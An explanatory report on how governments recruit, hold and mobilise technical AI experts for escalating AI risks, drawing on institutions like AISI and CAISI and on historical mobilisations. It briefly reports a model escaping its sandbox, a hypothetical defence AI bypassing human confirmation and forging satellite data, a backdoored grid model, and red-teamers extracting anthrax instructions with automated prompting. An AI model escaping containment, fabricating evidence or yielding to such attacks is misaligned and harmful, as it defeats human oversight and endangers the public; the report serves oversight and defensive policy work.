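# Preparing technical experts in government to respond when AI risks escalate

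## Who these experts are and where they work

Governments employ a small number of technical experts, people who can build, test, secure or diagnose AI systems. Policy generalists may know AI law or AI diplomacy well but cannot diagnose a faulty system. The difference matters most in an emergency. When an AI system causes serious harm, or is about to, a government may have days to act, while hiring an outside specialist usually takes months. Preparing means finding, training, placing and keeping experts in advance, and arranging for others to come in at short notice, steps that together form a pipeline. Most of the concern is with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a handful of companies build.

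### What it means for risks to escalate

Escalation can begin with a jump in models' capabilities. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Nobody had yet come to harm, but governments had to learn quickly what the model could do. The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after the announcement.

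A serious incident is the more familiar case. On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. During third-party testing, the model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and reached the open internet.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes a scenario in which hackers break into a frontier company, steal the weights of a model with strong abilities in biological design and spread them on criminal forums. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Once the weights have spread, nobody can recall them. The experts' first job in this scenario is to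 judge how dangerous the model is outside the developer's control and which measures would fit that danger. They also help other companies protect their own weights.

### What a technical expert can do that a generalist cannot

LawAI works through a hypothetical case in detail, in which a defence ministry's AI system for detecting military threats starts raising alert levels on its own. The system reports high confidence that an attack is coming, although no human source, intercepted signal or satellite image supports this. It bypasses the step at which analysts must confirm an alert, and when operators query it, it produces forged satellite data as justification. A generalist can see that overriding a correct warning would leave the country unprepared and that believing a false one could start a war, but cannot find out why the system behaves this way.

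The cause may be an enemy who is feeding the system false data or has broken into the computers it runs on. The system may also have developed a fault, since a model that keeps learning from live data can drift away from the behaviour that testers approved. Or its training may have given it aims its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment.

The right response depends on what caused the problem. If it was an attack, the urgent task is to cut off the attacker and preserve the evidence. If the model has drifted, engineers may be able to restore an earlier saved version. That does little good if the original training was at fault, and other systems built on the same model may then share the flaw.

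To tell these apart, experts go through the system's logs, check the pattern of its decisions for signs of manipulation, and trace who supplied and altered the model. They also examine its internal workings. In LawAI's story, they find that the weights have drifted over months of learning, so that a few features now classify minor exercises as the prelude to a full-scale attack.

Real cases may be harder to classify. In another of LawAI's scenarios, a hostile state has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal, in a model that defends the American power grid. This is an attack, but it came through the model's supply chain, and the grid's own cybersecurity team finds no malware or active breach. Both scenarios are invented, and LawAI does not claim to know how likely either is, but they are useful because they describe the work in detail.

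Generalists have their own role in that work. In another LawAI scenario, a company's model begins to reveal classified information. Officials first obtain legal orders to shut off access to the model. Technical experts then work with the company to determine how much leaked and whether other models could do the same. LawAI expects these experts to join mixed teams with specialists in fields such as biosecurity and people who know how agencies coordinate in a crisis.

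### Advisory posts and technical posts

Some technically trained people in government never work directly with AI models. They work on legislators' staffs, in ministers' offices or as science advisers, and turn technical findings into questions, options and decisions. The letter about Kimi K3 is typical of what such offices produce. In it, Khanna asked how the Commerce Department would measure the risks of advanced Chinese models with downloadable weights while its testing centre had no permanent director. Staff need some technical knowledge to write that question, and more to recognise a poor answer.

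People in technical posts work on the systems themselves. Evaluators run structured tests, called evaluations, to learn what a model can do or how it behaves. This includes red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The New York Times watched four experts at the British institute try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies so that they can fix them. Security engineers protect models and the software around them from theft and tampering. Incident analysts work out what happened after something goes wrong.

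The American government's main body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most writing about the centre still uses the second name. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams:

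- Agent Security tests whether outsiders can hijack AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, or poison the data they rely on.
- Cyber measures how well models find and exploit software flaws.
- Chem/Bio measures their chemical and biological abilities.
- Frontier Assessment tests new models with their developers before release and briefs officials on the results.
- Applied Systems studies how AI performs in real use.
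- Partnerships manages agreements with companies and universities.

Incident response does not appear among the duties of any of the six, although the centre has published recommended practices for it.

A good test result changes little if nobody close to the decision uses it. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the news outlet Transformer in the summer of 2026, describes how the Trump administration came to block Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but its results seem to have had little influence compared with the views of officials and business leaders who had access to the president. Britain connects its technical experts to decision-makers more closely, since Jade Leung is both the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

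The US government has since moved in that direction. On 12 October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). By November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that politics will now shape the centre's findings, while others expect it to gain standing and perhaps money. If the three officials spend their time advising, the centre, which is very small, will also have three fewer senior people to test models.

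### The institutions

AI security institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI. Britain's AISI, founded in November 2023, is one of the largest. The New York Times found that it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, with backgrounds in British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI cannot regulate anyone, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. CAISI, its American counterpart, is in a similar position. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works with developers under voluntary agreements and leads the US government's unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes.

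Defence and intelligence agencies need experts to work on classified AI risks and to assess the AI systems they buy. ARI, an American advocacy group, argued in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* (2026) that without its own specialists the Pentagon cannot independently judge the commercial models it is adopting. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs a programme that tests the security of AI on the battlefield, and the National Security Agency has an AI Security Center. Outsiders cannot tell how many experts the National Security Agency has, because its work is secret. LawAI cites a 2023 finding by congressional auditors that the Pentagon could not properly identify its own AI workforce. The State Department has a smaller presence, the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, lists it with CAISI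 as a centre of technical capacity that has neither a basis in statute nor adequate funds. Mahmood also argues that only the federal government can coordinate classified threat assessments across agencies, however many researchers companies employ.

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories do AI research, have long experience with nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, and have a supercomputer of the largest class. One of LawAI's interviewees thought the staff shortage was less severe there than elsewhere, and said the laboratories have more expertise than people generally realise. Federally funded research centres, which the government sponsors but does not run, have a similar role. MITRE and RAND operate some of them. Many of the centres' staff are already cleared to see classified information, which makes them easier to call on in an emergency.

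The TRAINS Taskforce connects several of these bodies. CAISI's predecessor set it up so that experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, and the National Institutes of Health could work together on the national security risks of AI models. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

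Regulators mostly know their own industries. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, studies the results and sets standards. ABC News contrasts this with AI, where testing depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. Few governments have a system for reviewing AI models as they review medicines or cars, but industry regulators still become involved once the businesses they oversee use AI. In the power grid scenario, officials told LawAI that the response team would probably include the federal energy regulator, which would then need someone who can follow the argument about backdoors.

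Technical experts in legislatures mainly advise. In June 2026, the House Science Committee worked on a bill that would write CAISI's duties into law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST, according to Transformer. Staff drafting such a bill have to understand what a testing body does and needs.

International bodies have the fewest technical experts of their own. The main international body for testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which links national institutes and has published a list of key practices and open questions in its field, according to NIST. Such a network relies on experts its members employ. Two institutes can also work together directly. In July 2026, weeks before Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox, AISI and CAISI tested the model together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive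 cyber operations.

### How few there are

CAISI had slightly over 20 staff when LawAI wrote about it in November 2025. Frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then employed hundreds of researchers on AI safety, security and alignment (making models behave as intended). LawAI does not say whether "hundreds" applies to each company or to all of them together, but even 200 researchers across the whole industry would be nearly ten for every CAISI staff member.

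The comparison leaves out the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, so it understates what the US government as a whole can draw on. It is a fairer measure of who can test a frontier model before its release, since such testing is CAISI's job and one of LawAI's interviewees called CAISI the government's leading group for assessing AI.

The gap has probably changed little since then. NIST gives no headcount on CAISI's careers page, which lists all six teams as not hiring. Transformer wrote in the summer of 2026 that Britain's AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, so if AISI had about 100 people, CAISI had at most about 33. In November ABC News described CAISI as tiny and mentioned departures. CAISI's annual allocation was $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

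### Building, holding and mobilising

No government is likely to close a gap of that size by hiring alone. LawAI thinks that permanently employing several hundred specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much for federal budgets and would probably be impossible under existing pay ceilings. The work therefore falls into three stages.

Governments build skills by hiring and training people now, before an emergency. They hold those skills by retaining their experts and keeping their knowledge current, which is hard because a year-old understanding of AI models may already mislead. They mobilise when a crisis begins, moving the experts they have to where the problem is and bringing in others from outside. Surge capacity is the ability to add many experts within days or weeks. One way to get it is a reserve, a list of vetted outsiders who keep their ordinary jobs until the government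 calls them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the creation of a reserve for the United States.

A government can do well at one stage and badly at the next. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But the centre lost two directors in 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns in April after four days and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. Weakness in the first two stages also weakens the third, because a government that brings in outsiders during a crisis needs someone inside who can judge whether they are the right people. LawAI found that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to make that judgment quickly.

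## Why place experts before risks escalate

Governments have four main reasons to bring in technical experts early. Hiring someone and getting them a security clearance takes longer than a crisis is likely to allow. Officials in an emergency tend to turn to people they already trust. An organisation with no experts of its own struggles to use outside advice. And when an issue suddenly gets attention, governments often adopt whatever proposals are ready. These reasons are independent and favour different kinds of preparation. Slow hiring could justify keeping a list of outsiders who already have clearance, whereas trust and the ability to use expert advice depend much more on people who already work inside government.

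### How the idea developed in AI safety

The British careers non-profit 80,000 Hours made this case to the AI safety community. *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (Bowerman, 2019) argued that the US government would probably play a key part in how AI developed, and that good outcomes seemed more likely if more people in government understood the technology and worried about its long-term effects. 80,000 Hours had talked to three senior US officials, three federal employees in science and technology, three congressional staffers, and a number of advisers and AI researchers. This was informed opinion from an organisation that wanted more people to enter the field.

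80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, updated in 2023) includes a rough estimate of how many people to prepare. At least 20 senior offices would probably be involved in decisions about advanced AI, and each should have someone who knows the subject. If a typical entrant has a 10% chance of reaching such a post, about 200 people need to start. The 20 and the 10% are both guesses. 80,000 Hours also warned that most of the 200 would achieve little, because influence depends on holding the right post at the right time. The odds look better for the government, because it needs only some of the 200 to be in position, and it matters little which ones.

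The advice has since become more urgent. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* told readers to work on AI sooner if they expected the most important decisions within three to five years. It recommended that they choose a short master's degree over a doctorate and consider fellowships or jobs on congressional staffs. In February 2026, the organisation's *Many AI policy careers won't matter* repeated the warning about doctorates. Its current guide, *AI policy in the US government*, advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step because promotion usually takes too long.

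This advice is mainly for people who want policy jobs, and it does not fully apply to technical posts. A team that tests models for biological risks may well want candidates with doctorates, even though a congressional office can do without them. But 80,000 Hours thinks that technical expertise matters more in federal agencies and think tanks than in most congressional jobs, and that few experts are usually involved when policy on a technical subject starts to change.

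### How long it takes to prepare someone

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025) gives the best available figures on delay. Even hiring under expedited legal powers routinely takes three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes from six months to over a year. A new arrival then has to learn who makes decisions, which systems the office depends on and how to brief people who have only ten minutes. Three months is a reasonable assumption for this learning, though nobody has measured it.

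Done one after another, these steps take 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 months at best and 6 + 12 + 3 = 21 months at the slow end, or longer if the clearance takes more than a year. The hiring figure may be too low. *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, from rebuilding.tech, gives six to nine months for critical technical roles, which would raise the total to between 15 and 24 months.

However, the steps can overlap. An agency could start the clearance while it is still hiring, and some posts need no clearance. The table shows how much this matters.

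| Path into the post | Shortest total | Longest total |
|---|---|---|
| Each step in turn, three to six months to hire | 12 months | 21 months or more |
| Each step in turn, six to nine months to hire | 15 months | 24 months or more |
| Clearance starts on the first day of hiring, which takes three to six months | 9 months | 15 months or more |
| No clearance needed, three to six months to hire | 6 months | 9 months |

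AI models can change a great deal in that time. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first model to complete the British institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A little under eight months later, on 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had beaten its hardest test network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. An agency that began recruiting on the day of the April report and took each step in turn would have had a new employee by December, but that person could not have seen the most sensitive intelligence until January 2027 at the earliest. Only a quick hire into a post that needed no clearance would have been fully useful by December.

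AISI also estimates the general trend by measuring the length of cyber task that models can complete on their own, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, the tasks would become about six times longer during a 12-month wait for a new expert and about 22 times longer during a 21-month wait. At the slower rate, they would become nearly three times and about six times longer. AISI cautions that these measures predict real performance only roughly, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly.

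The comparison has limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the December tests, and a simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. The warning time before an actual attack, from the first sign of danger to the moment action is needed, could also be much shorter than eight months. Or it could be longer, because AISI had tracked cyber abilities since 2023, and a government that followed the trend could have started hiring well before April 2026.

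Slow hiring is therefore a strong argument for starting early, but a weaker one for permanent posts, because a government could also give outsiders security clearances in advance and leave them in their jobs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy favours this partly because the experts with the most current knowledge usually work where the newest models are built. An official who left a frontier company two years ago has a clearance, but their experience is out of date. However, outsiders may not be available when the government needs them. The institute expects that a crisis will disrupt companies too, and that they may resist lending specialists they suddenly need.

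### Trust built before an emergency

Ministers and members of Congress cannot master every subject, so they rely on people whose judgment they trust. 80,000 Hours wanted experts to build that trust on smaller, current problems before the harder ones arrived. It pointed to Covid-19, when long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers almost overnight. Someone who first meets a minister during an emergency has to show that they are competent and discreet while explaining what has gone wrong.

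Trust between governments and companies matters as much, particularly where a testing body can't require companies to cooperate. In December 2025, AISI was already helping companies find and fix weaknesses before release, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Four months later, it had access to Mythos for safety testing. The earlier work probably helped it get that access, although Anthropic may have had other reasons to choose Britain.

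Experts placed in government can still have little influence if decision-makers don't personally trust them. CAISI's test results seem to have counted for little when the Trump administration blocked the same model. The centre's staff had the knowledge but weren't close to the people who made the decision. An agency that places experts early but keeps them away from senior officials should expect its experts to have little influence too.

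Trust can also disappear when a new administration takes over. Political appointees usually leave with the administration that chose them, and 80,000 Hours warns that even a donation to one party can close off many jobs under the other. Career civil servants stay through these changes, so an agency that wants lasting relationships has good reason to put at least some of its technical experts in career posts.

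### Using what outsiders know

Even if most experts work in companies and universities, a government usually can't manage with their advice alone. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, two scholars of innovation, explained why in 1990. They coined the term absorptive capacity for an organisation's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. That ability depends mostly on what the organisation's people already know. Without a background in a subject, they may not notice that a new finding is important or see how it relates to their employer's problems.

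Cohen and Levinthal studied firms, using evidence on research spending in American manufacturing. In their view, research leads to new products and also keeps a firm able to understand discoveries made elsewhere. They doubted that a firm could quickly buy this ability by hiring consultants or new staff, since part of it is knowledge of the firm's own routines and needs. They also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer recognises the developments it would need to respond to.

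The theory fits government fairly well. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, orders defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include shared intelligence about threats and joint red-team exercises. An agency can sign such an agreement without technical experts, but it needs them to do its part in the exercises and to judge whether a company's account of a weakness is complete. Mahmood wants agencies to hire experts who know which AI systems to buy, how to integrate them into government computer systems, and what new capabilities mean for wider strategy. All three tasks involve using outside knowledge to make decisions.

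There is less evidence on how many people this takes. A profit-seeking firm finds out fairly soon when it has misread a technology, but a government may not find out until an emergency, so a shortage of knowledgeable staff can go unnoticed for years. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that staff who share too much background talk easily to one another but become worse at listening to outsiders. A government team recruited entirely from one company could have this problem. Even so, absorptive capacity is probably the best reason to have permanent experts as well as a reserve, because without permanent experts nobody inside government can brief the reservists, check their work or explain it to a minister.

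### Proposals that are ready when attention arrives

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues reach the top of the agenda in Washington, mainly in health and transport, for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three processes that usually run separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists develop and debate proposals, often for years. Elections and shifts in public mood change what is politically possible. Occasionally the three come together briefly, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Someone with a finished proposal can then attach it to a current problem, but the window often closes before anyone can draft a new one.

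Washington seems to have had such a window in the spring of 2026. Until then, the Trump administration had placed relatively few limits on AI companies. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives in June as a turn towards caution. The first directive set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber abilities of frontier models. Trump signed it on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The timing suggests that Mythos helped to open the window, but does not prove it.

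The second directive, NSPM-11, required the federal personnel office to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had published a detailed proposal for such a reserve seven months earlier, so the memorandum's drafters had one available, whether or not they used it.

This example also weakens the case for placing experts in government, because the proposal came from a think tank. Outsiders can prepare for policy windows too, and they often have more time to write. Insiders matter more once a policy is adopted. 80,000 Hours thinks carrying out a policy is often harder than coming up with it. The memorandum, for example, gave agencies 120 days for at least seven tasks, including a training curriculum and standard methods for testing AI in national security. Since even expedited hiring takes three to six months, agencies had to do most of this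 with the staff they already had.

Kingdon did not claim that the ideas governments adopt are good. When governments act quickly, people with proposals ready have an advantage, even if their proposals are bad. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is another reason for technical experts to be in government already, where they can point out that a popular measure will not work. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had more often done good by stopping harmful policies than by starting excellent ones.

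### Whether new staff gain influence in time

Critics of early placement can accept all of this and still think it is too late, because promotion in government is slow. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying the companies were close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, a graduate who joins an agency now may still be drafting other people's briefings when governments make the most important decisions. That graduate might have done more good at a company. 80,000 Hours itself advised people in 2023 to take a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington if they could get it.

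This is a serious objection to the kind of career that 80,000 Hours described in 2019, in which people spend years working their way up. It applies less to technical posts. An evaluator of any rank who finds a way around a model's safeguards has produced something useful, and the company can fix the weakness within days. 80,000 Hours also points out that decision-makers often defer to agency experts and congressional staff, so even fairly junior people can make a difference.

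That reply is most convincing for offices that send test results straight to companies or senior officials, and weak for offices where results pass through several layers of management. If time is short, governments should favour experienced people who can enter at a senior level. 80,000 Hours makes an exception to its warning about the civil service for people who already have a strong record elsewhere. Hiring graduates still makes sense for a government that expects AI risks to keep growing for a decade.

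### Whether the work will last

Insiders may also lack the power to make anything permanent. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Biden had also issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, with instructions on AI for defence and intelligence agencies. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), Trump replaced that memorandum with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. A single sentence of NSPM-11 rescinds both the memorandum and the guidance that officials had written under it.

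The dates strengthen this objection. The executive order lasted less than 15 months and the memorandum about 19, while an expert who takes each step in turn needs 12 to 21 months to become fully useful. Someone whose recruitment began on the day Biden signed the executive order would have been ready between October 2024 and July 2025, which is anywhere from shortly before the order ended to some months after. What is lost when a policy is replaced can also matter. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

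But the experts' skills can outlast the orders they worked under. The Commerce Department announced CAISI's predecessor within days of the 2023 executive order, largely to carry out duties the order gave it. The centre still tests models, although the order is no longer in force. NSPM-11 tells agencies to recruit technical staff faster by using special hiring and pay powers, and asks for new methods of testing AI systems. Someone who learned to evaluate models under Biden's memorandum could do much of the work that Trump's requires.

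Legislation would offer more protection. ARI wants Congress to write a reserve of cleared AI experts into the annual defence bill, so that a later president could not end it alone. Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, is also troubled that CAISI has no statute behind it. He fears that a future administration might impose its own political aims on such bodies. People who disagree about the Biden administration's policies evidently agree on this. However, a statute cannot make experts stay. CAISI survived two changes of director in 2026, but it lost the experience of the people who left, and a new order cannot restore it.

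### Inside work and outside pressure

Some people think that experts would achieve more by pressing governments from outside. Politicians act when they are under enough pressure, and voters, journalists and companies' employees can build that pressure much faster than an adviser can. In a poll that 80,000 Hours cites, 65% of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who work for the government cannot easily campaign. White House staff, for example, have to advance the administration's policies whatever they personally believe. Experts in government may even do harm if their presence suggests to the public that somebody has the risks under control, which 80,000 Hours lists as one way that government work on AI could backfire.

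The July 2026 letter is a good example of outside pressure because its signatories have first-hand knowledge and no official position to protect. They want the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, so that it could slow the research if necessary. IFP examined their argument and found real evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less certainty about how much automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. IFP still concluded that some preparation is justified.

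80,000 Hours answers the case for public pressure with the example of the American opioid crisis. Voters broadly supported federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. Those laws dealt mainly with prescription drugs, while illegally made fentanyl drove the later increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. So public demand can produce laws that miss a changing threat. But the example does not show that more experts in government would have prevented this, because the United States already employed many specialists in public health and drug enforcement.

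The campaigners want the government to pace AI research. To do that, it would have to know how much of the research companies have automated, and whether companies and rival countries are keeping to their agreements. Only people with technical skills could find this out, and they would need access to companies' systems and, in some cases, to classified intelligence. If the campaign succeeds, the government will need more of these people, and need them sooner.

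Public pressure can therefore determine whether a government acts, and experts inside it affect whether the action works. An individual may have to choose between campaigning and working in government, because a public campaign can make a later government job harder to get. But a government recruiting experts can hire people who have campaigned. Many of the people best able to help it in a crisis work at the companies whose employees signed the letter, and it would lose some of them if it counted public criticism against candidates.

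## What earlier mobilisations of experts show

American and British governments have had to gather technical experts quickly several times since 1940. That June, as France fell, scientists persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). A year later it became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) has trained outbreak investigators at the US public health agency, the CDC, since 1951. The US government created the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) in response to a bomb threat against Boston in 1974. In October 2013, engineers from private companies helped repair HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, and the White House later founded the US Digital Service to repeat their success. Britain set up a Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, then used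 it as the model for its Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which became AISI.

| Case | What existed beforehand | How fast people arrived | What authority they had | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDRC and OSRD, 1940 | Strong laboratories, little federal money for them | Over 200 research contracts in the first year | Own budget, direct access to the president | Abolished at the end of 1947 |
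| EIS, 1951 | Two untrained recruits | 23 officers, about ten months after applications picked up | Helps states that ask for it | Still running, with 95 officers |
| NEST, 1974 | Weapons laboratories, no response team | Never reached the city in 1974; two hours' readiness by 1986 | Advises the agency in charge | Still running, on $260 million a year in 2023 |
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | Many contractors, no clear leader | One week after a White House call | White House backing | US Digital Service, 2014 |
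| Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | Good vaccine science, little manufacturing | Chair in post within about a month | Chair reported to the prime minister | Split between other bodies in 2022 |
| Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | Almost no AI researchers in the ministry | Chair in post within two months | Chair reported to the prime minister and technology secretary | Became AISI after about six months |

### What existed beforehand

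The wartime effort began with plenty of scientists but almost no organisation. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) started with only its eight members. It soon decided to pay universities and companies for research instead of doing the work itself, so it could use laboratories that were already running.

In the summer of 1940 the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) surveyed academic institutions to learn what facilities, researchers and projects each one had. Insiders called the list "the Bible" and relied on it throughout the war. The government was also compiling the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, which recorded individuals' skills on punched cards and eventually held several hundred thousand names. But the NDRC found its own senior people largely through its members'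 acquaintances. The roster may still have helped agencies fill more ordinary vacancies, but for the hardest posts recruiters probably learned more from a colleague's recommendation than from a punched card.

The underlying science also had to exist already. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the committee's leaders, thought that basic research should be done before a crisis. The American radar programme, for example, depended on the cavity magnetron, which a British mission brought to the United States in the autumn of 1940.

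The EIS had a much weaker start. Its founder, Alexander Langmuir, became the CDC's chief epidemiologist in 1949. In *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (1980), he recalled that a year of hard recruiting produced two young physicians, who were keen but completely untrained. Fear of biological warfare then persuaded officials to authorise a larger programme. *Giants on Clay Feet* also credits that fear with helping the young CDC win money and powers.

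The recruits came because of the draft, however, rather than out of fear. The Korean War began in June 1950, and Congress approved a draft of doctors that would take effect in July 1951. Within one week in September 1950, Alexander Langmuir, who was setting up the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), received applications from physicians who preferred to serve their time as epidemiologists. Twenty-two physicians and one sanitary engineer reported for duty the following July. This first class owed at least as much to conscription, which no AI agency can use, as to the training methods that people who want an EIS for AI often cite.

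In both British cases, ministries had few specialists of their own. The Vaccine Taskforce could draw on strong university research, including a candidate vaccine at Oxford, and its chair, Kate Bingham, was a biotechnology investor who knew the industry. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who took over the AI taskforce in June 2023, said his department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

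### How fast people arrived

The Boston bomb threat is the clearest example of a government that had the experts it needed but could not deploy them. In May 1974 an extortionist demanded $200,000 and threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in the city. According to *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009), officials told a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to assemble a search team. The government had some of the world's best nuclear scientists, but Michigan Public (2024) reported that missed flights and faulty equipment kept them from entering Boston. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two counterterrorism officials at the US Energy Department, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) that scientists and equipment landed at different airports. The team also had no power drills to fit radiation detectors in its rented vans.

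The threat was a hoax, so the failure did no harm. That November a government memorandum made one office responsible for searching for lost or stolen weapons and responding to bomb threats. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reported that by 1986 NEST could send out scientists within two hours. Most of its members still had ordinary jobs at the nuclear laboratories. They took part in exercises and agreed to go when called, and the government had prepared their equipment and transport.

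NEST responded quickly to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began at four in the morning. By mid-afternoon, a NEST helicopter was measuring radiation around the plant, and late that evening an Energy Department team briefed the state's governor. The data helped persuade officials not to order a general evacuation. Tilden and Boyd believe this saved lives, because mass evacuations nearly always kill some people, although nobody can know how many would have died.

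HealthCare.gov crashed at its launch on 1 October 2013. Time's *Obama's Trauma Team* reports that the White House reached Mikey Dickerson, a Google engineer, by phone on 11 October while he was visiting friends at another technology company. He and one of those friends, Gabriel Burt, started listing others who could help, and by 18 October Burt was at a contractor's office in Maryland. The website could handle heavy use by 1 December.

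Personal networks sped up both the website rescue and the NDRC, but they also narrowed the choice of people. Gross and Sampat found that ten states received 90% of OSRD's research spending. OSRD's leaders expected criticism for this and accepted it, because they wanted institutions that could start with the fewest new staff and buildings. The NDRC could also review a project within a week, and researchers usually started work with only a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

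Even so, the wartime scientists had time that a government facing an AI crisis may lack. The NDRC began work more than 17 months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By October 1941, two months before the attack, OSRD's research had involved 78% of America's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. Spending rose about 23-fold, from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. OSRD itself had only 850 full-time paid employees at its peak, and 1,500 staff in all. Most of the people doing the research worked elsewhere, including more than 4,000 at the radar laboratory it funded at MIT.

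A mobilisation can also be much smaller than its planners expect. Between 1974 and 1996 NEST evaluated more than 100 nuclear threats and incidents, of which only about a dozen required a deployment. It could send up to 600 people and over 150 tons of equipment, but had never sent more than 45 people. Its scientists did much of their most useful work remotely, judging from a letter or a drawing whether a threat was real. An AI response team might similarly have many reports to assess but few that require travel.

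### What authority they had

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led the wartime programme, had his own budget and could go directly to Roosevelt, but he still had to negotiate with the armed forces. In his proposal, he promised to supplement military research and leave existing laboratories in charge of their own work. The Naval Research Laboratory nevertheless saw the NDRC as a competitor, so Bush bypassed the laboratory by winning support from other naval offices.

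He could not order companies to help either. The NDRC's first contracts let the government decide who would own any patents, and several firms refused to sign. They were asked to lend their best researchers at cost, and might have lost the right to use the resulting inventions. After long negotiations, the committee gave most companies first claim to the patents and kept a free licence for national defence. In its malaria programme, OSRD let companies submit compounds in confidence, which helped it collect information from more than 100 firms and institutions. An AI agency could face the same problem if it asked developers to share details of their models in an emergency.

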